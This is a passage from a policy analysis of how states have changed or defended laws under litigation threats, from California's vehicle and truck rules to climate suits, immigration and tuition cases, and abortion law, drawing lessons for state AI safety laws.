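| Start of the quotas | 2003 models | 2005 models | Injunction |
| Credits for hybrids | Based partly on fuel economy | Based on features such as voltage and motor power | Lawsuit |
| Protection for the rest of the rule if a court strikes down part | None | Severability clauses | Lawsuit |
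| Cars with no emissions | 2% of a large carmaker's California production | The same, or a share of about 250 fuel cell cars by 2008, with hybrids making up the difference | Cost and technology |

The California Air Resources Board's *Proposed Amendments to the Zero Emission Vehicle Regulation* (2003) lists the legal challenge and the state of the technology as separate reasons for the changes. The evidence for the second reason was strong. A midsize battery car still cost about $17,000 more to make than a conventional one, and an outside expert found that battery costs had not fallen much since 2000. The board considered making only the changes the lawsuits required, as some supporters of electric cars wanted, but decided against it.

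The drafts also suggest that the fuel cell option did not come from the carmakers' legal claims. The January proposal had already removed every reference to fuel economy, but it did not include the option. Staff added it in March after hearing from carmakers and others that the quotas were unrealistic. Those complaints were not independent of the lawsuit, however. CARB acknowledged that the federal suit had helped slow or halt carmakers' plans for battery cars, and carmakers could bargain harder while they had no rule to obey.

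The new option reduced the number of zero-emission cars by less than the figures for the early years suggest. Under the 2001 rule, CARB had expected carmakers to supply between 4,450 and 15,450 electric cars starting in 2003, according to Automotive Fleet's *CARB Holds Firm to its Zero-Emission Vehicle Rules* (2001). The new option required only about 250 fuel cell cars by 2008. However, carmakers had saved up so many credits, partly from small vehicles that went no faster than 25 miles an hour, that the old rule might not have forced them to build another zero-emission car until 2009. For 2015, CARB projected about 24,500 full-size zero-emission cars under the old rule and about 16,700 zero-emission cars under the new one, roughly a third fewer. For 2020, the difference was about 11%.

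In both California and Colorado, companies sued before the state had enforced the rule against them, and the federal government backed the companies. Each state then stopped enforcement and adopted a weaker rule that its own officials already wanted. But California's regulators gave way only after a judge had found that the carmakers were likely to win. They also got more in return, because the carmakers agreed to drop all of their suits, while xAI kept the right to challenge Colorado's new law.

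Courts later rejected the carmakers' legal theory. In 2007, another judge in the same Fresno court rejected an industry challenge to California's greenhouse gas standards for cars, and so did a judge in Vermont, according to Environmental Defense's *Federal Court Rebukes Auto Industry Challenge to Clean Car Program*. The Fresno challenge also relied on federal fuel economy law. The 2001 rule might still have been struck down, because it referred to fuel economy directly. In March 2026, the federal government used the same 1975 fuel economy law to sue over California's current car rules, in a complaint published by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026).

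### Why Washington has more power over cars than over AI

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles but lets California ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. Other states can then adopt California's standards. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California had no reasonable basis for calling its standards as protective as the federal ones, that the state does not need them, or that they are not feasible. *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, describes this system.

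California cannot enforce a vehicle standard until it has a federal waiver, so an administration that opposes the standard can block it by denying the request or not answering it. A state AI law needs no federal permission, so the federal government has to win a lawsuit or change federal law to block it.

Congress can also cancel waivers, as it did for several California programs through resolutions that President Trump signed in June 2025. California is challenging the resolutions in court. In June 2026, the administration tried to reclassify four other waivers, but California won a preliminary injunction that September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026). *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards* (Beamer, 2026) reports that the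 order stops the EPA from requiring Congress to approve a long-standing exemption.

### A promise not to sue

Between 2021 and 2023, CARB adopted three sets of rules for trucks. Advanced Clean Trucks required manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission trucks. The Omnibus rules lowered the limit on nitrogen oxides from new heavy-duty engines by 75% from 2024 and by 90% from 2027. Advanced Clean Fleets required fleets to switch to zero-emission trucks and required manufacturers to sell only zero-emission medium- and heavy-duty trucks in the state from 2036.

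The truck makers' trade association sued in 2022, arguing that the Omnibus rules did not give manufacturers the four years' notice that federal law requires. It dropped the case when the EPA began considering a waiver. That fall, CARB opened talks with the industry. CARB said in court filings that it feared defending its rules against further suits would make it harder to plan for cleaner air. This is more direct evidence of a threat's effect than most disputes provide, although CARB explained its reasons about three years later, while defending the deal in court.

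The talks produced the Clean Truck Partnership in July 2023. CARB agreed to bring its 2027 nitrogen oxide standards closer to the federal ones, let manufacturers sell more of their older diesel engines if they offset the emissions, and give four years' notice of new rules, according to PBS SoCal's *California and Manufacturers Strike Deal Over Zero-Emission Trucks*. By December 2024, CARB had marked most of its promised steps as complete, though the change to the 2027 standards had only reached a public workshop (California Air Resources Board's *Clean Truck Partnership Commitments* (2024)).

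In return, the manufacturers promised not to challenge the rules or their waivers, or support anyone else who did. They also promised to obey the rules in California whatever the courts decided about CARB's authority. California had used the concessions to get protection from litigation, including suits it might lose.

### How the truck rules came apart

In November 2023, CARB asked the EPA for a waiver for parts of Advanced Clean Fleets. It withdrew the request on January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office. Withdrawing avoided a likely refusal but left CARB unable to enforce those parts. No court had ruled against them, so the change of administration explains the withdrawal better than any lawsuit.

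In May 2025, CARB settled a suit that Nebraska and other states had brought against the fleet rule. It agreed to propose repealing the requirements for large private fleets and for trucks that serve ports, but kept those for state and local government fleets. It also agreed not to enforce the 2036 sales requirement without a waiver. The lawsuit led to the planned repeal, but the rule had already lost most of its practical effect because CARB could not enforce it without a federal waiver.

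The Clean Truck Partnership collapsed that summer. On August 7, the Justice Department told three manufacturers to stop complying with it, calling the deal illegal, according to Transport Topics. Four days later, the four largest manufacturers sued CARB, saying they were "caught in the crossfire" between state and federal orders. The United States joined the suit on August 20.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also investigating the deal under antitrust law. It closed the investigation on August 12, after the manufacturers committed in writing that the partnership was unenforceable and that they would not sign another like it. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) objected that competitors had signed one document limiting their sales and might try to enforce it against each other. It also objected to the manufacturers'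 promise to obey rules that CARB might have no authority to impose, which FTC staff called the "Dead Hand Provision."

CARB sued the manufacturers for breach of contract on October 27. Four days later, Judge Dena Coggins barred it from enforcing the partnership. She found serious questions about whether the Clean Air Act preempted the partnership, and treated CARB's suit as proof that the manufacturers faced real harm. But she refused to block the underlying rules, because the manufacturers had not shown that the rules would cause irreparable harm (Climate Litigation Database, *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board*, 2025). The two sides were still arguing the case in June 2026 (Law360, *Daimler Truck North America LLC et al v. CA Air Resources Board*).

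California had already made many of its concessions when it lost what the manufacturers had promised in return. The manufacturers' lawsuit made that possible only after Congress had canceled the waivers and federal agencies had threatened companies that kept their promises. A state could not lose a waiver over AI, but the antitrust objection might still apply. If a state asked the leading AI developers to sign a joint safety agreement limiting what they released, the Federal Trade Commission could call it a deal among competitors to restrict output. A statute, or a separate agreement with each developer, would be safer.

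### Federal suits over climate change

The Justice Department is not known to have filed its own suit against a state AI law, but in the spring of 2025 it sued four states over climate policy. It sued two of them, Hawaii and Michigan, to stop them from suing fossil fuel companies over climate change, which neither state had yet done.

| State | What the federal government opposed | Did the state go ahead? | Result |
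|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | A planned suit against oil companies | Yes, the next day | Federal suit dismissed in April 2026 |
| Michigan | A planned suit against oil companies | Yes, in January 2026 | Federal suit dismissed in January 2026 |
| New York | A 2024 law charging fossil fuel companies for climate damage | Yes, it defended the law | Struck down in August 2026 in a case that other states and industry brought |
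| Vermont | A similar 2024 law | Yes, it is defending the law | Argued in March 2026; no known ruling |

The United States sued Hawaii on April 30, 2025, to block the state's climate lawsuit against oil companies, which Hawaii filed the next day (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss*, 2026). The court dismissed the federal suit for lack of standing. The Justice Department had warned that Hawaii would try to regulate greenhouse gases, but the court found that the state's claims were about deceptive marketing (Jones Day, *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit*, 2026). A judge in Michigan also found no standing. In July 2026, the Hawaii court changed its dismissal so that the government could file again (Mealey's, *Federal Hawaii Climate Change Suit Dismissed Without Prejudice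 In Altered Judgment*, 2026).

Hawaii sued within a day of the federal suit, which suggests that its case was ready and that the federal suit did not deter it. Michigan waited longer, but that alone does not show that the federal suit caused the delay. The Justice Department was not deterred either, and in May 2026 it sued Minnesota over a case against oil companies that was already in court.

New York's Climate Change Superfund Act was meant to collect $75 billion from coal, oil and gas companies, based on their share of emissions from 2000 to 2024. In May 2025, the Justice Department filed nearly identical complaints against New York and Vermont (Georgetown Law's *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes*). A federal court struck down New York's law in two other cases, one brought by 22 states and fossil fuel groups and the other by business associations (Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes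 Down New York's Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026)).

On August 31, 2026, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes held that the Clean Air Act preempted New York's law. She relied on a 2021 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York and Vermont, which had rejected New York City's attempt to make oil companies pay for climate damage. She also found that charging foreign producers would interfere with foreign affairs (Holland & Knight, 2026). The 2021 decision also binds the Vermont court, so Vermont's law may be struck down too.

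New York had good reason to fight a case it might well lose, because even a 5% chance of collecting $75 billion is worth $3.75 billion, far more than a legal defense costs. A legally safer version of the law would have raised much less. AI safety laws do not raise that much money, so a state has less reason to defend one when it is likely to lose. But the New York ruling rested mainly on the Clean Air Act, and opponents of AI laws have no similar federal statute to use.

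### California's climate disclosure laws

California passed two laws on corporate climate reporting in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2024, partly on free speech grounds.

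That September, legislators gave CARB six more months to write its rules for SB 253 and let corporate groups file combined reports, but kept the 2026 reporting dates. The suit does not explain these amendments well. Governor Newsom had called the deadlines "likely infeasible" when he signed SB 253, before anyone had sued, and combined reports reduce companies' costs but do not address their complaint about compelled speech.

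In August 2025, a trial judge refused to block either SB 253 or SB 261. On November 18, six weeks before the first risk reports were due, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force. The court gave no reasons, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). The order covered members of the groups that had sued, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal*. Those groups include the national and state chambers of commerce, so the order reached many companies.

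CARB also moved the first deadline for reporting emissions from June 30 to August 10, 2026 (Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025)). The reason is more likely that CARB needed to finish the rules than that it was responding to the lawsuit. The court had not blocked the emissions reporting law, and a six-week delay would do little to satisfy companies that object to reporting at all.

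The judges may have treated the two kinds of report differently because emissions reports contain measurements, some of them estimated, while climate-risk reports require judgments about the future. The timing could also explain the split. Risk reports were due on January 1, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that companies would have had to engage in speech "that can't be undone" (CalChamber's *Ninth Circuit Court Pauses Enforcement of Senate Bill 261* (2025)). Emissions reports were not due for months.

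The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on January 9, 2026. It had not ruled by mid-January, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument In Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), and no later decision was found. A ruling that upheld only SB 253 would support AI laws that require developers to report incidents and test results more than laws that require them to publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk.

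## What do federal lawsuits over state immigration laws show?

In 2010 the Justice Department sued Arizona over a law on illegal immigration. The governor wanted to keep the law, and the state defended it up to the Supreme Court. In 2025 the department sued Texas over a 24-year-old law on college tuition for undocumented students. The Texas attorney general wanted to be rid of the law, and the state agreed the same day to a consent judgment that ended it.

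### Arizona amends its law within a week

Arizona Governor Jan Brewer signed *Senate Bill 1070* on April 23, 2010. The law required police to check the immigration status of anyone they lawfully came into contact with and reasonably suspected of being in the country illegally. It also created state crimes, such as failing to carry federal registration papers. Opponents said it would lead to racial profiling. One Phoenix police officer sued because he thought he would have to question children near a school he patrolled.

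Legislators passed amendments, HB 2162, on April 29, and Brewer signed them the next day. Opponents had already filed three federal lawsuits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arizona lawmakers modify immigration law* (2010). The table compares the original law with the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2162* (2010).

| Provision | SB 1070 as signed | After HB 2162 |
|---|---|---|
| When police must check immigration status | Any "lawful contact" | A stop, detention or arrest while enforcing another law or local ordinance |
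| Race, color or national origin | Police may not consider "solely" these, except as the constitutions permit | Police may not consider these, with the same exception |
| First offense of not carrying registration papers | Misdemeanor, with an extra charge of at least $500 | Misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $100 and up to 20 days in jail |
| Repeat offense | Felony | Misdemeanor, with up to 30 days in jail |
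| Minimum daily penalty for agencies that limit immigration enforcement | $1,000 | $500 |

The fear of losing in court probably explains much of this. The first two changes match the opponents' claims about profiling, and JURIST's *Arizona governor signs bill amending controversial immigration law* (2010) quotes Brewer as saying that the amendments "specifically answer legal questions" raised by critics. But activists were also calling for a boycott of Arizona, and a congressman wanted baseball's All-Star Game moved out of Phoenix. The legislators may not have given up much, since the law's drafters said they had always expected police to use it only during stops and arrests.

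Through the end of 2010, HB 2162 also required Attorney General Terry Goddard to follow the governor's directions in any lawsuit over SB 1070, and it let the governor hire other lawyers to defend the law. Goddard, a Democrat, opposed SB 1070. Legislators thus prevented him from making the kind of agreement that Colorado's attorney general later made with xAI.

### The amendments answered the wrong claim

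The Justice Department sued Arizona on July 6, 2010. It argued mainly that federal law preempted SB 1070, and the amendments had done little to address that argument. When it announced the suit, the department warned of a patchwork of state immigration policies, much as President Trump complained in his 2025 order of 50 different sets of AI rules.

On July 28, a day before SB 1070 was due to take effect, Judge Susan Bolton blocked four provisions, including the status checks. The law had a severability clause, so she refused to block all of it. She noted the private plaintiffs' claims about racial profiling but did not analyze them.

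One of the amendments even helped the federal government. SB 1070 required police to determine the immigration status of "any person who is arrested" before releasing them. Arizona asked Bolton to read this as covering only people whom police suspected of being in the country illegally. She refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *United States of America v. State of Arizona* (2010), after comparing the two versions of the law. The sentence before the arrest requirement, which did require suspicion, had not mentioned arrests until HB 2162 added them. She concluded that legislators had written two separate rules and that the amendment had changed only the first.

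On her reading, police had to check the immigration status of everyone they arrested, including citizens. Tucson alone had arrested and immediately released 36,821 people in fiscal year 2009. Checking so many people would delay the release of legal immigrants and take up federal officials' time, so the broad reading strengthened the preemption claim. Legislators who had spent longer on the amendments might have noticed the problem with the second sentence and fixed it.

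Bolton also treated the possibility that other states might pass similar laws as a reason to rule against Arizona. The Justice Department had cited a newspaper report that at least 18 other states were considering such laws, and she wrote that these would worsen the burden on federal resources.

After a federal judge blocked parts of Arizona's immigration law in 2010, Governor Jan Brewer said she might ask legislators to "tweak" it to meet the court's concerns, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Federal Judge Blocks Key Provisions of Arizona Law*. But she also appealed the ruling, and defending the law did not keep her from winning a full term that November.

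### What was left after six years

In *Arizona et al. v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal law preempted three of the four blocked provisions: the state crimes of not carrying registration papers and of working without authorization, and a power to arrest some immigrants without a warrant. The Court let the status checks go ahead because state courts might interpret them as not requiring police to hold anyone longer. It also listed the limits written into that provision, including the rule on race that HB 2162 had tightened, so the amendment may have helped a little.

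In 2014, the federal government dropped its claim against the status checks, and Arizona accepted a permanent injunction against the provision that made it a crime to transport or harbor undocumented people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Arizona*. Civil rights groups continued their own suit. Judge Bolton dismissed six of their seven claims in 2015, according to Yuma News Now's *Settlement reached in SB 1070 lawsuit*, and the groups appealed.

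Arizona settled with the plaintiffs in September 2016. It agreed to pay $1.4 million in legal fees and to send police Attorney General Mark Brnovich's narrower interpretation of the law, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona attached to its *Order Approving Parties' Joint Case Disposition* (2016). Brnovich told officers not to prolong a stop or an arrest to check someone's immigration status. He said they could skip the check if they were too busy or if it might obstruct an investigation.

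Arizona lost most of what it had wanted from SB 1070, mainly because judges ruled against it. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Arizona’s once-feared immigration law, SB 1070, loses most of its power* (2016) overstates the settlement's effect. Courts had already blocked most of the law's other main provisions, as the ACLU of Arizona's *SB 1070* (2017) shows. Attorney General Brnovich's limits on detention came largely from earlier rulings, and his opinion was only advisory, so a later attorney general could replace it.

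### Five states copy Arizona

In July 2010, the Migration Policy Institute's *Focus Remains on Arizona as Justice Department Files Lawsuit against SB 1070* predicted that other states would probably copy the law if it survived in court. Five states passed their own versions in 2011, before the case was decided and while Bolton's injunction was still in force.

| State | Compared with Arizona's law | What happened in court |
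|---|---|---|
| Utah | Softer: required status checks mainly after arrests for more serious offenses | Blocked on the day it took effect; in 2014 a judge upheld the checks with limits and struck down other parts |
| Indiana | Softer: no general duty to check status | Two provisions blocked in 2011, later permanently |
| Georgia | Softer: allowed checks but did not require them | Checks blocked in 2011 but revived on appeal in 2012; a ban on transporting and harboring stayed blocked |
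| South Carolina | Similar | Several provisions blocked in 2011; checks revived in 2012; settled in 2014 |
| Alabama | Stricter: also covered schools and private contracts | Partly blocked in 2011; settled in 2013 |

Supporters of the Utah and Georgia bills said they had written them to withstand a lawsuit. Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, asked legislators to drop the police checks. But businesses in these states also feared boycotts like those against Arizona, and they lobbied against copying its law too closely. Legal caution and business pressure both gave legislators reason to soften the bills, so it is hard to separate their effects.

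Softening the laws did not prevent lawsuits. Civil rights groups sued all five states, and judges blocked at least part of every law. Softening may have made a federal suit less likely, since the Justice Department sued Alabama, South Carolina and Utah but did not sue Georgia or Indiana. Indiana's attorney general later stopped defending the state's provision on warrantless arrests, after the Supreme Court rejected a similar one in Arizona's case.

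Alabama's legislators could see what had happened in Arizona, but their law, HB 56, went further than Arizona's. It required public schools to record the immigration status of new students, barred undocumented people from many kinds of official transactions, and made many contracts with them unenforceable. A federal appeals court blocked the schools provision in October 2011, within weeks after it took effect.

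In May 2012, Alabama amended its immigration law to narrow the list of banned transactions and ease some rules for businesses. Legislators kept the schools provision, which judges had already blocked, despite Governor Robert Bentley's concerns about it. They also required the state to publish the names of some undocumented people who appeared in court. Business complaints explain these amendments better than lawsuits do, because legislators worried about losing in court would have started by changing the blocked provision. In November 2011, police had embarrassed the state by arresting a visiting Mercedes-Benz manager under the law.

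Alabama settled in October 2013, six months after the Supreme Court refused to hear its appeal. The state accepted permanent injunctions against several provisions, including the one on schools. It also agreed that police could not hold people just to check their immigration status, and paid $350,000 in legal fees.

No known study isolates the effect of the litigation on the spread of these laws. At least 18 states were reportedly considering such laws in 2010, and only five passed one in 2011. Those counts are consistent with the lawsuits discouraging some states, but most bills fail anyway. If the lawsuits had been the main obstacle, more states should have copied Arizona's status checks after the Supreme Court let them go ahead in 2012, but no such wave followed.

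### Texas gives up its law in a day

In 2001, Texas became the first state to offer in-state tuition to undocumented students. To qualify, they had to graduate from a Texas high school after living in the state for three years. A 1996 federal law bars a state from giving undocumented people a college benefit based on residence unless the state offers the same benefit to every US citizen, wherever they live.

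Some Texas legislators tried to repeal the tuition law in 2025, but their session ended on June 2 without a final vote. Two days later, the Justice Department sued the state, arguing that the 1996 law preempted the tuition law. Attorney General Ken Paxton joined the department in asking for a consent judgment the same day, and Judge Reed O'Connor signed it within hours. The judgment permanently barred Texas from applying the tuition law to undocumented students.

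The department's claim had some legal support. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers Texas had suggested in another case that the tuition law might be open to a preemption challenge. But the law could also be defended. California's Supreme Court had upheld a similar law in 2010 because eligibility depended on attending a California high school, which some residents of other states had done. That argument would have been harder to make for Texas, whose law mentioned residence directly, and nobody made it before O'Connor signed the judgment.

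Critics call this kind of friendly settlement collusive. After the settlement, others tried to defend the law, including affected students, civil rights groups and a community college. O'Connor refused to let them join the case, and they appealed. They faced a harder task than Paxton would have, because they had to show that they had a right to take part before they could argue that the law was valid.

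In the decision rule described earlier, S is negative for an official who would rather not have the law, so even a 99% chance of winning gives that official no reason to defend it in court. A federal suit gives such an official a way to end a law that the legislature has declined to repeal.

### Some states agree and others fight

The department went on to bring similar suits against other states. Their results depended heavily on whether the state defended its law.

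| State | State's response | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Agreed the same day | Law ended in June 2025 |
| Oklahoma | Agreed the same day | Law ended in August 2025 |
| Nebraska | Reached an agreement with the department | Judge approved it in June 2026 |
| Illinois | Defended its laws | Judge blocked them in July 2026 |
| Virginia | Agreed, then changed its position | Judge upheld the law in October 2026 |
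| New Jersey | Asked the judge to dismiss the suit | No known ruling |
| California | Defending its law | No known ruling |

In Nebraska's case, the judge was upholding an agreement between the state and the Justice Department, according to The College Fix's *Federal judge ends in-state tuition for Nebraska’s illegal immigrants* (2026). The case looked like a court victory for the department, and Deese (2026), in *DOJ scores win after Nebraska ceases in-state tuition for illegal immigrants*, reported that a judge had struck down the law. Because the state agreed to the outcome, the case is better evidence of how Nebraska's leaders responded to the lawsuit than of how a court would have ruled if they had contested it.

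The Illinois case is better evidence of how strong the federal claim is, because the state contested the lawsuit and lost (Schroppe, 2026, *Judge blocks Illinois laws giving illegal immigrants in-state tuition*). The ruling was the administration's first tuition victory in a Democratic-led state, according to The College Fix's *Illinois illegal immigrant tuition scheme struck down by judge* (2026).

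Whether a state law survives a federal lawsuit can depend on who the state's attorney general is. In December 2025, Virginia's attorney general, Jason Miyares, a Republican who had just lost reelection, agreed to a consent judgment against the state's law on in-state tuition for undocumented students. His Democratic successor, Jay Jones, took office in January and withdrew the state's consent before a judge had approved the agreement. That October, a federal judge ruled that the law did not violate federal law, and the Justice Department seemed likely to appeal (Pitchon (2026), in *Undocumented students still eligible for in-state tuition after federal court ruling*). If the judge had approved the agreement before Miyares left office, Virginia would have lost a law that the court later found valid.

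The department sued four more states in August 2026, according to ABC News' *DOJ sues 4 states that allow some noncitizen residents to qualify* (2026). New Jersey argued that the administration was trying to "find a conflict where none exists" (Law360's *NJ Pushes Judge To Scrap DOJ's Immigrant Tuition Challenge*). California's case was still going in early December, according to LAist's *Trump suit is latest in California’s long fight over in-state tuition* (2026).

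### Why AI laws are in a different position

The federal government has a stronger legal position on immigration than on AI. In Arizona's case, the Supreme Court relied on Congress's power over naturalization, the federal government's control of foreign relations and many detailed statutes. It struck down the state crime of not carrying registration papers because Congress had taken over the whole subject of registering immigrants. In the tuition cases, the Justice Department can point to a statute that specifically limits what states may do. Congress has passed nothing comparable on AI, so a state that defends its AI law against a federal preemption claim should have better odds than Arizona did.

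Better odds of winning in court help a state only if its lawyers defend the law. A judge should approve a consent judgment only if it rests on a plausible legal claim, but that claim need not be strong enough to win at trial. An AI law could therefore be well protected against a hostile president and still be struck down in a suit that the state's own attorney general welcomes.

That danger seems small for now in California, New York and Illinois, where Democratic leaders support their states' frontier AI safety laws. It is greater in states where the attorney general sides with the administration against the legislature, or where voters could elect one who does. Arizona's legislators dealt with the problem in 2010 by putting the governor in charge of the defense. That works only while the governor supports the law, and Colorado's governor had his own objections to the state's AI Act.

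## Do legislatures write laws with the courts in mind? Evidence from abortion law

Arizona's legislators amended their immigration law within a week of its signing, partly because they feared losing in court. Abortion law offers a larger sample for studying how often legislatures behave this way. The Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion in Roe v. Wade in 1973 and withdrew it in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization in 2022. In between, states passed hundreds of restrictions, and federal courts upheld some and struck down others. Researchers could therefore compare what legislatures did after different rulings.

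### How much rulings change what states pass

For *How states learn from the success or failure of other states' laws* (2016), the political scientist Rachael Hinkle collected every state abortion law of six kinds passed from 1973 to 2010, including waiting periods and parental consent requirements. She matched them with federal appellate rulings on whether such laws were constitutional. Without a ruling, a state had about a 1.5% chance in a given year of adopting a type of law that another state already had. After the Supreme Court upheld such a law, the chance was 1.9%.

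That is a relative increase of 27%, but the absolute change is small. If those yearly rates held for ten years, a state's chance of adopting the law would be about 17% rather than 14%. Hinkle's journal article, *Into the Words* (2015), reports that rulings against a law had an effect of similar size and could reduce the probability of adoption by up to 28%.

Rulings had a larger effect on how legislators worded their laws. Hinkle used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each new law repeated the text of earlier ones. The usual figure was about 3%. It rose to 7% if the Supreme Court had upheld the earlier law, and to 21.1% if the state's own federal appeals court had upheld it. An appeals court's rulings bind every state in its region, so copying a law it has upheld is the safest way to draft a new one.

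These results show how legislatures react to rulings, not to the threat of a lawsuit. A legislature that drops a bill because it expects a lawsuit leaves no new law to compare with the old ones. Two earlier studies come closer to measuring anticipation. *The Preemptive Power of State Supreme Courts* (Langer and Brace, 2005) examined when states adopted abortion and death penalty laws. It found that legislators considered the ideological makeup of their state supreme court and how likely someone was to challenge the law there. Legislators can see who sits on a court before it rules, so this looks like anticipation.

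*The Supreme Court and Morality Policy Adoption in the American States* (Dana Patton, 2007) found that states were less likely to adopt policies that the US Supreme Court had suggested were constitutionally doubtful than policies it had upheld or never addressed. Legislators therefore seem to have treated policies the Court had never addressed more like those it had upheld than those it had questioned.

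One objection to findings like these is that politics drives both the courts and the laws. A conservative state tends to have conservative judges and restrictive abortion laws, and statistical controls may not fully separate the two. Chen, Levonyan and Yeh, in *Can Policies Affect Preferences?*, addressed this problem by using the random assignment of judges to cases. A judge's politics, religion and ethnicity help predict how he or she will rule on abortion, so chance partly determined which states won. Using abortion cases from 1971 to 2004, they found that the verdicts affected state restrictions on abortion. They also found a brief backlash against legal abortion, especially among Republicans, so a ruling can create political demand for the kind of law the court disfavors.

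### Where the effect is weak or missing

Studies of other subjects give less reason to think that legislatures avoid passing bills because of the courts. In *Anticipation and Retaliation*, Blackstone (2009) examined bills from 1989 to 2000 and found little evidence that Congress refrained from passing them when the Supreme Court's views made a hostile ruling likely.

But Congress can respond to the Court by changing a bill's content, which a count of enacted bills would miss. Blackstone's account of religious freedom laws is an example. After the Supreme Court dropped a strict test for laws that burden religious practice, Congress restored it in 1993. In 1997, the Court struck down the restored test as applied to the states. A new broad bill passed the House but died in the Senate. In 2000, Congress passed a version that covered only land use and people in institutions such as prisons, and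 the Court unanimously upheld it five years later. Blackstone also found that Congress was significantly less likely to pass bills that tried to completely reverse the Court's legal doctrine than bills that only changed policy within it.

In *Congress, the Supreme Court, and Judicial Review*, Segal, Westerland and Lindquist (2011) tested whether, conversely, the Supreme Court holds back because of Congress. They found that the Court was less likely to strike down federal laws when it was ideologically distant from Congress. The justices did not seem to worry that Congress would override a particular constitutional decision. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, attributes the effect to fear of retaliation, since Congress can cut the Court's budget or limit the cases it hears.

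Congress appears bolder than state legislatures, perhaps partly because a state can't cut a federal court's budget or limit its jurisdiction, and so has less reason to expect a federal judge to hold back. The number of states with similar laws may matter, though. Lindquist and Corley found in *National Policy Preferences and Judicial Review of State Statutes* (2013) that a ruling's impact on similar laws in other states strongly affected Supreme Court justices' willingness to strike down a state statute.

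State legislatures do not always respond strongly to their own courts either. *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?* (Walters and Ash, 2023) compared state laws with state supreme court decisions on the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power legislatures can hand to agencies. Decisions enforcing the doctrine explained only about 1.5% of the variation in how much power legislatures delegated.

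Walters and Ash also found some evidence that enforcing the doctrine led legislators to write vaguer laws, which give agencies power implicitly. A state that wrote a vaguer AI law would risk a vagueness claim like the one xAI brought against Colorado.

Elections can also encourage legislators to pass laws that courts may strike down. Black and Shay (2018), in *States Testing the Legal Limits*, studied all 50 states from 1971 to 2010 and found that the Supreme Court was more likely to strike down a statute from a state with more competitive elections. Legislators in close races may gain more from passing a popular bill than they lose if a judge blocks it.

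Economic models of judicial review suggest how this could happen. *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing* (Fox and Stephenson 2011) shows that courts can encourage leaders to pass bold but unwise laws, because a judge may rescue them from the consequences. Courts can also discourage such laws by alerting voters that the government acted without good reason. Ward and Gabel extended this model to the timing of review and found that review after a law's effects are known never produces more posturing than review beforehand, and often produces less. A pre-enforcement suit brings review beforehand, so if a judge blocks a law before it takes effect, its sponsors can take credit for passing it without answering for its effects.

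### Bans that legislators passed to bring a test case

Some sponsors of abortion bans wanted to be sued. Before 2022, the Supreme Court did not let states ban abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. Conservative legislatures still passed bans that applied earlier in pregnancy, and Bakst, in the UC Davis Law Review, describes many of these bans as attempts to create a case that the Supreme Court would review.

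Thinking about the courts led Alabama legislators to write a stricter abortion law in 2019. The law banned almost all abortions, and its sponsor, State Representative Terri Collins, said openly that its purpose was to challenge Roe. Legislators rejected exceptions for rape and incest, which supporters feared would weaken the bill's argument that a fetus is a person. When Governor Kay Ivey signed the bill, she acknowledged that it might be unenforceable for the time being. A federal judge blocked the law that October, before it took effect.

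Mississippi's more moderate ban, which applied after 15 weeks of pregnancy, was the one that succeeded. A judge blocked it the day after the governor signed it in March 2018, and the state lost again on appeal. The Supreme Court had gained new conservative justices by the time it agreed to hear the case in 2021. It upheld the ban in Dobbs and overruled Roe.

The earlier worked example shows why such a strategy can make sense even when a state is likely to lose. Suppose a state keeps its narrow law, worth 60, while it defends an added ban that would be worth 40. If the ban has only a 5% chance of surviving, the package is worth 60 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 − 5 = 56.6, which is 3.4 less than the narrow law alone. But if a win would also set a precedent that the sponsors value at more than 68, the ban becomes worth passing, because 5% of 68 is 3.4. People who want to end abortion nationwide could easily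 value such a precedent more than the state's own law.

A FindLaw column about South Dakota's near-total abortion ban of 2006 argued that legislators must have some leeway to pass laws they know violate current precedent, because the Supreme Court sometimes abandons its precedents. The column conceded that the line between a permissible test and defiance of the Court isn't entirely clear. The ban never became a test case, because opponents put it to a public vote instead of suing, and voters rejected it that November.

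Advocacy groups can organize test cases across many states at once. *Courts-First Federalism* (Yingling and Mallinson, 2024) describes how groups write model bills, persuade states to pass them, and then use the resulting laws in litigation. The paper offers an initial test of this argument using model laws from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. If the strategy works, a law passed by one state can lead to a ruling that binds the other 49. Groups can also get such laws passed through ordinary lobbying, but that is much harder to observe.

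### Texas leaves nobody to sue

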